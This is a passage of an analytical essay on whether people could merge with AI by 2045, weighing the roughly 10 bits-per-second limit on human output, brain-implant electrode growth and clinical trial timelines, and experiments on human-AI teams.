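Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink, believes that fingers are too slow for communicating with AI and that a faster connection would let people live in symbiosis with it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) argues that the fingers aren't the main limit. It estimates that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, no matter how people produce it.

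Their simplest example is an expert typist who types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Tasks that separate thinking from movement give similar results. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion takes in 65 bits, or roughly 12 bits a second.

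The estimate is approximate. Zheng and Meister's own table ranges from about 5 bits a second for memorizing binary digits to as many as 50 for recognizing objects. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle also puts the limit below 50, for both perception and behaviour. He writes for Paradromics and so has a commercial interest in faster implants. All these figures are far below the roughly one billion bits a second that the senses gather.

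The BrainGate speech implant carries a little under 5 bits a second by Zheng and Meister's method, about half the typist's rate. Better implants could close that gap and perhaps reach the speed of ordinary speech. If the estimate is right, any further gains would be limited by how fast people can decide what they want to say or do. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would work as well for him as an implant.

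More electrodes may not help much. Hahn (2025) finds that the quality of movement signals in the BrainGate data rises only with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so going from 100 to 1,000 would help about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. A company's test of its hardware can also be misleading. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports more than 200 bits a second for Connexus, but that is how fast the device can transfer data, not how fast a patient can communicate.

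Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, explains why reading more of the brain need not speed up communication. An implant might detect a word that someone considered and rejected, or an action they prepared and then cancelled. The person still has to choose and confirm a message, which takes time however many neurons the implant records.

The limit is a stronger objection to Musk's plan than to Kurzweil's because it applies to choices people express through behaviour. Information flows much faster inside the nervous system, where the optic nerve alone can carry up to 100 megabits a second. An extra layer of the brain would have to connect to this internal flow, and Jiang accepts that researchers don't know whether people think much faster than they act.

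To work as another layer, however, the cloud would have to send signals into the brain as well as receive them, and the results in the table above all come from reading signals. Attempts to write detailed information have gone badly. Engineers have spent decades building implants that send camera images to the nerve cells of the eye, but Zheng and Meister report that every patient remained legally blind. Without a fast route into the brain, a person would learn from the cloud at the ordinary speed of 10 bits a second. Someone who studied day and night for a hundred years at that rate would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

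### Does a person improve the team?

Studies of people working with AI can test the assumption behind Wiblin's bird, that the human part would add nothing. Chess has the longest record. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but for some years afterwards a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone. In a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two amateurs using three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs then improved so much that a human partner now adds little or nothing in most games.

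Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat people alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Teams did worse at making decisions than at creating content such as text or images. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most of the AI in them was far weaker than today's.

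Newer experiments show that people using an AI model can do worse than the model alone. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems. AI models working alone named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time. People who consulted the same models did so only about a third of the time, no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Many of those who consulted a model left out important details or missed the right answer when the model gave it.

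*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports a more encouraging result. In an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, one person with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two people without it. This shows that AI can replace a human colleague, but the experiment didn't test whether a person with AI did better than AI alone.

These results support Wiblin on tasks where the goal is fixed and AI is already better. They provide little evidence about who should choose the goal, because the experimenters chose it in advance. A patient, for example, may add nothing to a diagnosis but still be the only one entitled to decide whether to have the operation.

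### Merger or dependence

In a physical merger, a device would become part of the system that produces a person's thoughts, so removing it would remove part of the mind. Close dependence requires only that people can't manage without a machine outside them. It is already common and can deepen without surgery. An implant doesn't necessarily turn dependence into a merger, because an implant that moves a cursor does the job of a hand and doesn't extend the person's mind.

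Most of the dated forecasts don't require either.

| Forecast | What has to happen to people |
|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 2026; Roodman, 2047; Johansen and Sornette, 2052 | Neither; the dates come from population, output or share prices |
| Korotayev, 2027 or 2029 | Neither; the dates come from turning points |
| Vinge, 2005 to 2030 | Neither; close links with computers are one of several routes |
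| Kurzweil, 2029 | Neither; AI matches people by itself |
| Guesses reported by Altman, 2025 to 2075 | Close dependence is enough, or AI surpasses people |
| Kurzweil, 2045 | A physical merger |
| Morris, 2103 | Neither for the index; a merger or replacement for the shift to silicon-based intelligence |

Kurzweil's date of 2045 is therefore the only one of these that would be wrong if AI became vastly more intelligent than people but did not merge with their brains.

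### What a merger in 2045 would need by 2035

Kurzweil's schedule leaves little room for delay. If a link first gave people thousands of times their natural capacity in 2035, and computing kept improving at the pace he now reports, that multiple would reach the millions in about 2048. The table lists what the link would need and how far researchers have got. The threshold of a million neurons is new and rather generous, since the brain has about 100 billion.

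| Needed by 2035 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Healthy people can get an implant | Trials are limited to people with serious medical conditions |
| The implant connects to at least a million neurons | Neuralink's implant has about 1,000 electrodes |
| It sends detailed, usable information into the brain | The trials described above mainly read signals |
| It works for decades, or surgeons can replace it safely | The longest BrainGate recordings lasted 7.3 years |
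| Its users clearly outperform people who use the same AI by voice or keyboard | The best users roughly match an able-bodied person with a mouse |

The number of electrodes in brain implants has doubled roughly every six years, from 96 in BrainGate's first implants in 2004 to about 1,000 in Neuralink's in 2024. At that pace, an implant would reach a million electrodes in the 2080s. Reaching a million by 2035 would require the number to double about every 13 months.

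Communication speeds have also improved slowly. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* gives a best rate of 3.7 bits a second in a 2017 study, compared with Neuralink's roughly 10 in early 2026. At that pace, the best rate in 2045 would be about 90 bits a second, a rough estimate from two results. Even a rate a thousand times higher than that would be slower than the optic nerve.

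Medical trials take years as well. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman (2026) stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental. The trial will follow participants for two years after surgery, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). If the last participant received an implant at the end of 2027, the results would be complete around the start of 2030. Approval would then cover people with severe paralysis, and companies would have about five years to show that brain surgery is worth the risk for a healthy person.

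Company promises are a poor guide to this schedule. At the end of 2025, Musk said Neuralink would begin "high-volume production" in 2026, according to *Elon Musk* in Becker's Hospital Review. Eleven months later, Neuralink had implanted its device in just over 30 people since its first operation in 2024.

AI could speed up some of the work on brain-computer interfaces. It already helps decode words from brain signals, and it might design better electrodes or find a way to connect to neurons without surgery. But even with AI, showing that an implant is safe for ten years would take ten years. Better AI would also make phones and keyboards more useful, so an implant would have to offer a larger advantage before a healthy person had reason to choose it.
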